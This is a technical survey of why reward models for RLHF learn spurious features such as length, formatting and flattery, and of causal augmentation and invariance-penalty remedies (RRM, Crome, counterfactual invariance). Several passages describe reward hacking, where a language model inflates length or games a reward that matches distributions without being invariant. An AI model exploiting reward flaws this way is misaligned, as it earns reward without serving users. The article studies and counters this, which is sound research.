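# Causal data augmentation and invariance penalties for training reward models

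## How reward models learn the wrong features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment because people couldn't read every response a language model writes during training. They fit the reward model to the choices of human raters, who see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of collecting these choices, fitting the reward model to them, and then training a language model to earn high rewards.

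Reward models are trained on data that records which of two responses was preferred, but not why. The preferred response may be correct, and it may also be longer, have more bullet points, or agree with something the user said. The reward model can learn to reward one of these accompanying features, and a language model trained against it then produces more of that feature without getting any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Causal data augmentation and invariance penalties are two families of methods meant to prevent this. Both start from an explicit account of what should cause a preference. Augmentation adds training pairs in which the accompanying feature no longer predicts the choice, while an invariance penalty raises the training loss whenever the rewards vary with the feature.

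### Training on pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual recipe takes a language model that can already follow instructions, removes the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and puts in its place a linear layer with a single output, $r(x,y)$. To connect these scores with choices, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

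$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where the difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 means a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2, which is a confident mistake, gives a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the margin and not on why a response was preferred, so any feature that increases the margin on enough pairs will lower the loss.

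Some researchers instead use a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both responses, labeled A and B, as one input and outputs a letter. The probability of "A" is used as the probability that response A is preferred. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which adds responses written for other prompts to the training data, uses this design because it can express every preference that Bradley–Terry scores can, and more, and because it has performed better. The order of the two responses is swapped at random, since position could otherwise become another misleading cue.

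Best-of-N selection is one of three uses of a finished reward model in this literature. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This does not change the language model, but a large N is still a hard test of the reward model because its rare flaws have more chances to determine which response is returned.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy and $\beta$ is a constant. The preference labels can come from humans alone, or a reward model can supply them. Liu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst as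 the training pair.

Reinforcement learning itself maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a response more probable when its reward is higher than a second network's estimate, and clips each update to limit how much the model changes in one step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network's estimate with the average reward over a group of responses to the same prompt.

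### Counting tokens

A spurious feature of a response predicts the preference label in the training data but should not affect the reward. Length is the standard example. Liu and colleagues point out that if the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

A reward model can lower its loss just by favoring longer responses. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs and the model can only add a fixed bonus $b$ to the longer response, its average loss is $0.8\log(1+e^{-b}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{b})$. The minimum is at $b = \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, where the loss is 0.50, down from 0.69 at $b = 0$, even though the model doesn't use the prompt. Learning to tell true answers from false ones would also lower the loss, but that is much harder to learn.

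Real datasets are less lopsided. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often picking the longer response gives the right answer on three datasets: 55.7% on WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), 59.6% on Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and 63.1% on RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Although these edges are small, the trained models' rewards for different responses to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. When Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's margin through training, most pairs stayed close to zero, and the confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer response. A minority of easy pairs may therefore have shaped the whole reward model.

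Overall accuracy does not show how much a reward model relies on length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) split a test set by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer. Their ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and 39.3% when the rejected response was longer, which is worse than chance.

The language model then learns to write longer responses. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO on WebGPT raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Against the model before PPO, the model trained this way won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned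 reward. The judges were language models, which may rate longer responses higher, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight ordinary responses gave even longer text and won only 48% and 52%.

More data from the same source does not fix this. The bonus of 1.39 minimizes the expected loss, so ten times as many pairs from the same raters and response writers would leave the share at 80% and only make the estimate more precise. A reward model would drop the bonus if it could measure quality perfectly and the raters did not care about length, but neither condition is safe to assume. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reducible error, which comes from limited data or model capacity, from irreducible error, which comes from flaws in the data. The paper warns that a larger dataset may even make reward hacking worse. "Irreducible"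 is a little strong, since data collected in another way could remove the flaw.

Discarding data is not an easy fix either. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until length differences were symmetric between chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, and on RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The problem has persisted since then. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models whose preference flips after a paraphrase, or after a warning is added to the better response and a line of praise to the worse one.

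### A causal vocabulary

Length can predict preference for several reasons, and they call for different repairs. Causal inference has names for them.

In a *causal graph*, each quantity is a node and each direct influence is an arrow, and the arrows never form a loop. If length itself sways raters, an arrow runs from length to the label. An *intervention* sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone, as when an experimenter pads a response to 400 words, whatever its topic, and asks the raters again. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in a single case, such as which response this rater would have picked if the losing one had been 400 words long.

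*Confounding* means that two variables correlate because they have a common cause, even if neither affects the other. A knowledgeable writer gives answers that are both longer and more accurate, so length predicts preference even if no rater cares about length. *Selection* means that the choice of which cases enter the dataset creates a correlation. If a curator keeps only responses that are long or accurate, every short response in the dataset is accurate, so length correlates with error.

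*D-separation* is the rule for reading independence off a graph. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they must then be independent given whatever is held fixed. Holding B fixed blocks a path that runs through B as a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A path where two arrows collide at B (A → B ← C) is blocked from the start, and holding B or any effect of B fixed opens it. For example, if length affects the label only by making a response seem thorough, then perceived thoroughness d-separates length from the label, and length should not predict the label among pairs that seem equally thorough. Inferring the graph's shape from independence in the data requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues make.

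### The benchmarks

Several benchmarks recur in the results. RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. It measures how often the chosen response gets the higher reward, and guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the model mostly has to pick the one right response out of four. Guessing gives 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. reWordBench, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), measures how much accuracy drops when RewardBench items are edited in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding typos or extra quotation marks.

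AlpacaEval 2 grades the language model instead. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, and the score is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict. It fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. Against its own normal answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Controlling for length changed these win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%.

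Benchmarks also have spurious features. In the maths items of RewardBench, every chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. A high score is also weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training. Frick and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the resulting language models. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The scores are less useful for predicting PPO results, because a high-scoring reward model can still do badly if it comes from a different model family than the language model it trains.

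### Earlier remedies

The first remedies targeted a single known feature, nearly always length. Singhal and colleagues applied a length penalty during PPO, but on two of their three datasets the reward then did not rise at all. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model alongside the main one to capture the length bias.

ODIN gives the reward model two linear heads on a shared network, one for quality and one for length, and fits the sum of their outputs to the preference pairs. Extra loss terms push the length head towards perfect correlation with the token count and the quality head towards none, and keep the weights of the two heads orthogonal. The developer discards the length head after training. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The accuracy gap between pairs with longer and shorter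 chosen responses improved much less, with accuracy at 82.4% when the chosen response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter. This may be because ODIN computes the correlation over a batch of different prompts, so the model can still tend to score the longer response in a pair higher.

Later work refined the same idea. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, which earlier methods had assumed was linear. Someone still has to identify and measure the feature, and flattery or a stock opening phrase is harder to measure than length.

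The data-based approach comes from text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few edits as possible, then added the edited reviews to the training set with the opposite label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the editing. Their classifier of book reviews had learned to associate "free" with bad reviews, because sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" were common. The program compared near-identical sentences with opposite labels to find the words that really carry the sentiment, replaced those words with antonyms, and flipped the label. "Boring" became "interesting" but "free" stayed, so "free" appeared in both good and bad reviews and became less predictive. On test reviews that people had edited,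 the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by 10 to 37 points, and the augmented classifier scored 12 to 25 points higher than the ordinary one.

The trick is harder to apply to reward models because the label belongs to a pair of responses and depends on the prompt, and "more accurate" has no dictionary antonym. RRM avoids this problem by using responses from other prompts. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), has a language model rewrite an answer, changing one quality at a time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and penalise differences in the distribution of rewards between groups of responses, such as short and long ones.

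## What causes the label and what ought to cause the reward

All three methods start from a causal graph, but the graphs differ on which features the reward should depend on. RRM sorts features by whether a reader needs the prompt to see them. The causal reward model of Wang and colleagues requires the developer to name the unwanted feature, while Crome uses a language model to list the wanted ones for each prompt. All three can choose the wrong features on ordinary requests, and none can identify the right ones from preference data alone.

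### The three graphs

In the graph that Liu and colleagues draw for RRM, the prompt $X$ and the responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ influence the label $C$ only through two numbers, the contextual signal $S$ and the context-free artifact $A$, so $P(C \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = P(C \mid S, A)$. $S$ measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. $A$ depends only on the responses and covers length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". Under hypothesis $\mathcal{H}_0$ no arrow runs from $A$ to $C$, and under $\mathcal{H}_1$ one does. The aim is a reward model that behaves as $\mathcal{H}_0$ describes.

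If $\mathcal{H}_0$ holds, d-separation gives two independence statements, $A \perp C \mid S$ and $A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2)$. The first means that among pairs with the same gap in quality, the longer response should win no more often than the shorter one. When $A$ is length, the second is true whatever the raters do, because the two texts completely determine their lengths. It has content only if $A$ includes some randomness of its own, as it does in the paper's formulas.

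Liu and colleagues also describe ODIN as the special case in which length is the only artifact. This seems inaccurate when length and quality share a cause. $S$ itself then correlates with length, so a model that rewarded only $S$ would satisfy $\mathcal{H}_0$ but fail ODIN's requirement of zero correlation with length.

In the graph of Wang and colleagues, $T$ is the prompt together with a response, $Z$ is a spurious factor such as length, $R$ is the true reward and $L$ is the human label. The label follows the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model, but an arrow also runs directly from $Z$ to $L$, because human labels are often biased. The reward model should use only the part of $T$ that $Z$ does not influence, which would make it counterfactually invariant, meaning that changing $Z$ alone would not change the reward. This way of splitting a text comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues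 (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who worked on text classifiers. Their graph has a dashed line, which stands for confounding or selection, where Wang and colleagues have an arrow. The arrow makes length a cause of the label.

Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, uses a graph that divides an answer's attributes into causal ones $c$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones $v$, which are numerous and mostly unknown. The true reward depends only on the prompt $x$ and the causal attributes, $R^* = f(x, c)$, so it is independent of $v$ once $x$ and $c$ are fixed. Causal and spurious attributes may still correlate, for instance because the answer writer's habits affect both. To tell them apart, Crome assumes that if the process were repeated with a different labeller or answer generator, the relation between $(x, c)$ and $R^*$ would stay the same, while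 correlations with $v$ might change.

The graph's caption for $R^*$ is "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward". Wang and colleagues rightly separate the human label from the ground truth. If raters favour length for its own sake, the label depends on $v$ but the ground truth does not. The formal argument in the 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues also requires that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward is a sum of a few causal attributes and products of two of them, and that no spurious attribute lies downstream of a causal one. The last assumption is hard to accept because, according to the published version, changing a causal attribute also changes some spurious ones. For example, adding the missing facts to an answer makes it longer.

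### When quality and artifact move together

Suppose that $\mathcal{H}_0$ and $\mathcal{H}_1$ are plain questions of fact about the raters. Proposition 3.1 of Liu and colleagues states that ordinary reward model training cannot always tell which is true. The proof is an example. Let the probability that the first response wins be $\sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$, leaving out a noise term, so that $\mathcal{H}_0$ means $\beta_a = 0$. If $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, then $A = kS + m$ for some $k > 0$, and

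$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m).$$

The left side gives the artifact no weight and the right side gives it a weight of one, but both assign the same probability to every label. For example, when $A = S$, the formulas $\sigma(2S)$, $\sigma(S + A)$ and $\sigma(2A)$ fit equally well, even though the first uses only quality and the last uses only the artifact. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these formulas.

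Real features are never perfectly correlated, so the proposition describes a limit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out what happens short of it. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the label as its outcome. The question is then which label a rater would have given to a pair that nobody showed them. Four conditions together make this answerable from recorded choices:

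- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the one this rater gives to this pair.
- *Unconfoundedness*: no hidden variable affects both which texts a rater sees and which they prefer.
- *Latent sufficiency*: a set of underlying features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of these features has some chance of appearing.

If all four assumptions hold, the average label among past pairs with the same features predicts the label for a new pair. Perfect correlation between features violates positivity, because some combinations of features never occur. Near-violations are common. For example, complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

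Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations hurt reward models' accuracy, using UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses carry scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training pairs. On test pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training scores to 57.8% at a training correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed most of the drop. The two scores' actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63. In this experiment, unlimited data would have been enough to separate the two features. That is encouraging for augmentation, because people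 can write the informative pairs that the training set lacked.

Without such pairs, a method has to rely on assumptions. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a model can recover the non-spurious part of the data, with or without a measured proxy for the spurious variable, but also notes that hidden variables of this kind are generally impossible to identify without assumptions about how the data arose.

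### Raters who really do prefer length

So far the problem has been to find out what causes the label. A harder problem remains when that question has a clear answer:

1. A feature causes the label if changing that feature alone would change which response raters choose.
2. Some raters choose longer responses because they are longer. If someone had padded the losing response, these raters would have switched.
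3. Length is therefore a cause of the label, and a correct graph of the labelling process has an arrow from one to the other.
4. In the purely causal sense, a feature is spurious only if it predicts the label without causing it.
5. So length is not spurious in that sense, and a reward model that pays for length describes these raters correctly.

The second premise is a factual claim and could be false, since the link between length and preference might be pure confounding. In that case, causal analysis alone would justify removing length. But Liu and colleagues say that artifacts can cause human preferences, and the arrow from $Z$ to $L$ represents that effect. Anyone who accepts this and still wants to remove length must hold that the reward should track something other than the label.

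The labels can't confirm the reply that length causes the label $L$ but not the true reward $R$, because nobody observes $R$. Suppose raters choose according to $\sigma(\Delta R + b\,\Delta Z)$, where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta Z$ are the differences between the two responses in true reward and in length. If the true reward were instead $R' = R + bZ$, raters who choose according to $\sigma(\Delta R')$ would produce exactly the same labels with no bias, since length is part of what they value. Proposition 3.1 needed quality and length to be perfectly correlated, but this problem remains even if they are uncorrelated and the dataset is infinite. A developer who knew everything about the raters' quality judgments except whether length belongs in them could measure $b$ exactly and still not know whether it is a bias or a legitimate taste.

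Deciding what ought to cause the reward requires a judgment about what the reward is for. Wang and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they explain that "true" causality means what the user, presumably whoever trains the reward model, believes is true. Veitch and colleagues are more open about it. They informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and they leave that decision to the analyst in each application. RRM's $\mathcal{H}_0$ is also easier to defend as a specification than as a finding, because the method adds examples whose labels its designers chose. It makes sense to specify that padding should earn nothing, because it wastes readers' time and a language model can produce any amount of it. These reasons concern how people will use the model, so analyzing the labels would not reveal them.

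Crome's stability assumption is easier to test empirically, since a developer could recruit new raters and see which relations persist. But the test can fail in two ways. If most people like long answers, that preference will persist across raters and pass for a causal relation. A legitimate standard can also vary between raters and so fail the test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon, while other users do not. They also used a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which every pair of answers has one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When each objective appeared in the training data only with its own type of prompt, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations. The prompt and the qualities of the answer do not determine a reward unless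 someone specifies whose objective counts.

Raters could also explain their choices, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains on such reasons. Its comparison methods improved only slightly as the number of preference queries rose from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features. A rater's reasons are better evidence of what they think should count than their choices alone, since few raters would cite length as a reason. But a rater swayed by length may sincerely report that the answer seemed thorough.

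### Four hard cases

A definition of "spurious" should at least sort familiar cases correctly. The table shows how each graph treats four of them.

| Feature | RRM | Causal reward model | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table the user asked for | Signal, if the feature is "gives the table requested"; artifact, if it is "contains a table" | Ignored if the developer names formatting | Causal if the language model lists it |
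| Fluency and grammar | Artifact | Kept unless named | Causal if listed, but the instructions discourage this |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | Signal | Ignored if named | Left out if not listed |
| Length of a report meant to be detailed | Signal as "detailed enough"; artifact as a word count | Ignored if the developer names length | Causal, as completeness or detail |

The requested table is Crome's strongest case. Srivastava and colleagues work through the prompt "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" The oracle LLM, which names the causal attributes, listed accuracy (weight 0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Elsewhere they call formatting and length spurious. These are consistent if a feature's status depends on the prompt, as it should. The causal reward model can't vary a feature's status by prompt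 once the developer has named formatting as $Z$, because invariance then applies to every prompt, including those that ask for a table. RRM's definition can handle this case only if one describes the feature as a match between request and response.

Fluency is the clearest counterexample to RRM's division. A reader can spot broken grammar without seeing the prompt, so grammar belongs to $A$, but it is also part of what makes an answer good. Gratuitous insults are another counterexample. If such features were moved into $S$, $A$ would no longer mean "whatever depends on the responses only", and the definition would need a list of exceptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that RRM treats prompt-independent features as spurious, and in their own model they keep style and length among the possible causes of the reward. The causal reward model handles such features better because it leaves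 alone any feature that nobody names. Crome could list fluency, but its instructions specify five attributes that "largely depend on the Question", which discourages listing a quality that every answer needs. One of its experiments uses fluency as an example of a commonly spurious attribute.

Agreement causes the opposite problem for RRM. Whether a response agrees with the user is impossible to tell without the prompt, so flattery counts as contextual signal, which RRM is meant to preserve. Wang and colleagues can name agreement as $Z$, and do so in an experiment where the phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one otherwise. In their prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and adds that they are not sure. The phrase is therefore true, and it is spurious only because of the decision that saying so should not earn a reward. Crome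 can leave agreement off its list of causal attributes, but the preprint by Srivastava and colleagues defines spurious attributes as functions of the answer alone, so agreement strictly can't be one of those either.

A feature such as length may raise the reward for one task and lower it for another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write the reward as $\beta(z - \gamma)^2$, where $z$ is how concise the response is and $\gamma$ is the best level for the task, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. For $\gamma$ to be the best level, $\beta$ must be negative. Suppose $\beta = -1$, with $\gamma = 0.8$ for a summary and $0.3$ for a story. A response with $z = 0.8$ then beats one with $z = 0.3$ by 0.25 when the user wants a summary and loses by 0.25 when the user wants a story. A reward that is invariant to conciseness scores the two responses equally in both cases. Similarly, if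 a developer names length as $Z$ when the task is a detailed report, the model loses the reward for adequate detail along with the reward for padding, unless it can recognise detail in some way that does not depend on length.

Crome avoids this by judging each prompt separately, but it relies on an oracle LLM for the judgment. Srivastava and colleagues compared the attribute lists that two oracles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, produced for 50 questions. The lists shared an average of 3.5 out of five attributes when one language model counted the matches and 3.7 when another did. So for a typical prompt, changing the oracle changes at least one of the attributes that the reward model learns to treat as causes.

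## Counterfactual invariance and the traces it leaves in data

Once a developer has decided that a feature should not affect the reward, that decision still needs a precise meaning. Veitch and colleagues gave it one for text classifiers. Let $X$ be a text, $Z$ the unwanted feature, and $X(z)$ the text that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

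$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z',$$

apart from texts that have probability zero. Wang and colleagues carry this over to reward models by letting the text be a prompt with its response and $f$ the reward. If $Z$ is length, an answer must earn the same reward at 50 words as it would at 400.

Nobody can check this in an ordinary dataset, because it contains the 400-word answer but not the 50-word answer the same writer would have given. One solution is to write the missing version, or have a language model write it, and compare the two rewards. Veitch and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need rewrites. They worked out which statistical patterns an invariant predictor must produce in ordinary data, then trained predictors to produce those patterns. Their method requires data in which $Z$ or a stand-in for it is recorded.

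### Three parts of a text

The derivation starts by dividing a text according to its causal relations with $Z$ and the label $Y$. The division is abstract, so nobody has to point to the sentences that make up each part. For a response whose length is the unwanted feature, the parts might be:

- $X_Z^\perp$, which $Z$ does not affect, such as whether the main claim is true.
- $X_Y^\perp$, which does not cause the label, such as filler that raters skim.
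- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which $Z$ affects and which also causes the label, such as a worked example that only a longer answer has room for.

A predictor is invariant exactly when it depends only on $X_Z^\perp$, and Veitch and colleagues prove that $X_Z^\perp$ exists whenever $Z$ is discrete. An invariant reward therefore gives no credit for the worked example, even if every rater valued it.

This does no harm if the association between $Z$ and $Y$ is *purely spurious*, meaning that once $Z$ is known, $X_Z^\perp$ contains everything in the text that helps to predict the label ($Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z$). Several of the results below need this assumption. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that associations that are not purely spurious are more common in language tasks. The association between length and preference is probably one of these, since a rater who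 wants a thorough explanation has good reason to like some of what a longer response adds.

### Marginal and conditional independence

Veitch and colleagues consider two causal graphs. In the causal direction, the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the text, as when a film-goer's star rating shapes the review that follows. In both graphs, confounding or selection may also connect $Z$ and $Y$. Their Theorem 3.2 states what must be true of any counterfactually invariant $f$:

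- If the label causes the text, then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- If the text causes the label, and $Z$ and $Y$ are not subject to selection but may be confounded, then $f(X) \perp Z$.
- If the text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and $Z$ and $Y$ are not confounded but may be subject to selection, then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

When $Z$ is answer length, the marginal condition $f(X) \perp Z$ means that long and short answers have the same distribution of rewards. The conditional version requires this only within the chosen answers and within the rejected answers, so the two distributions can still differ overall.

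These statements follow from the graphs by d-separation. When text causes label, quality and length both point to the label, so the label is a collider and quality is independent of length. But if a curator selects cases by both label and length, inclusion in the dataset is also a collider, and conditioning on it links quality to length through the label. Conditioning on the label blocks that path but opens any path on which the label is a collider, which is why the third case assumes that there is no confounding and that $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ plays no role. When label causes text, the label is a fork between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$, so conditioning on it makes them independent.

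The two conditions generally conflict. Suppose the conditional one holds, so that chosen answers have reward distribution $F_1$ and rejected answers have $F_0$, whatever their length. If a share $p_z$ of answers of length $z$ are chosen, the overall reward distribution at that length is $p_z F_1 + (1-p_z)F_0$. This distribution is the same for long and short answers only if $p_{\text{long}} = p_{\text{short}}$, meaning length does not predict the label, or $F_1 = F_0$, meaning the reward does not predict it.

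Enforcing a mismatched condition can push the reward in the wrong direction. Suppose raters choose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, and an invariant reward averages 2 among chosen answers and 0 among rejected ones. Long answers then average 1.2 and short ones 0.8. If the data are anti-causal, this gap is legitimate, and forcing it to zero means either subtracting 0.4 from the reward for long answers or making the reward worse at separating chosen answers from rejected ones.

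The opposite mistake can create a bonus for length. Suppose half of the long answers and half of the short answers are good. Raters choose good answers 80% of the time if they are long and 60% if they are short, and bad answers 40% and 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones ignores length and meets the marginal condition. But 67% of the long chosen answers are good, compared with 75% of the short ones, because a short answer had to be better to be chosen. Among rejected answers, 25% of the long ones and 33% of the short ones are good. A developer who requires long and short answers to have the same average reward within each group could add 0.08 to the reward of every long answer, which would introduce the length bias the condition was meant to remove.

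Veitch and colleagues saw such effects in classifiers of product reviews. On anti-causal data with an artificial marker as $Z$, changing the marker flipped 1.4% of predicted labels after training with the conditional penalty and 2.8% at best with the marginal one. When $Z$ was the reviewer's sentiment, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than with no penalty.

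### The parallel with fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness had already named these conditions. If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance is *counterfactual fairness*, which means the decision would have been the same had the person's race been different. Marginal independence is *demographic parity*, or equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Conditional independence is *equalized odds*, or equal rates across groups among people with the same outcome. Demographic parity and equalized odds are competing definitions of fairness, and Theorem 3.2 implies that the causal structure determines which of them a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies.

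Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match counterfactual fairness with a different condition for each of three kinds of biased data. With measurement error, the case closest to biased raters, it corresponds to demographic parity. In their example, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether the person commits it. With selection on the label, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds. With selection on the predictors, as when a bank has loan records only for people who chose to deal with it, it corresponds to calibration, $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$. RRM's requirement that the artifact be independent of the label given the contextual signal has the same form as calibration.

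In the graph of Wang and colleagues, length distorts the label, which fits the measurement-error case. Anthis and Veitch simulated that case using a dataset on personal incomes and an invented protected attribute. Their counterfactually fair predictor had a demographic parity gap of −0.0005, but its gaps on equalized odds and calibration were 0.09 and −0.82. A developer who checked it for calibration would have rejected it even though it was counterfactually fair.

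### Matching distributions, changing scores

Passing the right test does not prove invariance. Imagine answers with two types of content, equally common at each length, and a reward model that scores them as follows:

| Content | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 |
| Type B | 1 | 0 |

Among both short and long answers, half score 0 and half score 1, so the marginal condition holds exactly. Yet changing the length of any answer changes its score. If the two types are also equally common among chosen and among rejected answers of each length, the conditional condition holds too. A language model trained on this reward could lengthen every type A answer, shorten every type B answer and get the full score without improving any of them. Comparing lengths within each type would expose the problem, but only if someone had recorded the type.

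Ordinary language contains similar cancellations. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes simple reviews in which a dish was or wasn't delicious, or was or wasn't disappointing. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use "wasn't", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, although changing either one reverses it.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their conditions, which concern distributions, and invariance, which concerns individual texts. Distributions can also match because the training data lack some values of $Z$ or because the graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and $X$. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum share of cases in which the outcome would stay the same if $Z$ changed. Their simplest model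 has a binary outcome and no confounding. If the same share $q$ of short and long answers score 1, the share of answers whose score would stay the same if their length changed can be anything from $|2q-1|$ to 1. That share is at least 80% when $q = 0.9$, but it can be zero when $q = 0.5$, as in the table.

Anthis and Veitch nevertheless call their conditions equivalent to counterfactual fairness because they assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, as those of types A and B do. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence of probability zero. Fawkes and Evans respond that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones also have measure zero. The defence looks weaker still for a trained reward model. Training with a penalty on differences between groups adjusts the network's weights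 until the distributions match, and it can achieve this by rewarding length in some answers and penalising it in others, so cancellation would not be a coincidence.

Another result from Fawkes and Evans seems worse for the whole project. In almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs $Z$ does not affect. If length altered every feature of a response, an invariant reward could depend only on the prompt, and the margin between any two responses to the same prompt would be zero. Fawkes and Evans also give an exception, a model in which $Z$ adds exactly 2 to a number, so a function that checks only whether the number is odd or even is invariant. Padding a response without changing its claims resembles this exception, but rethinking the whole answer to fit a word limit is less likely to.

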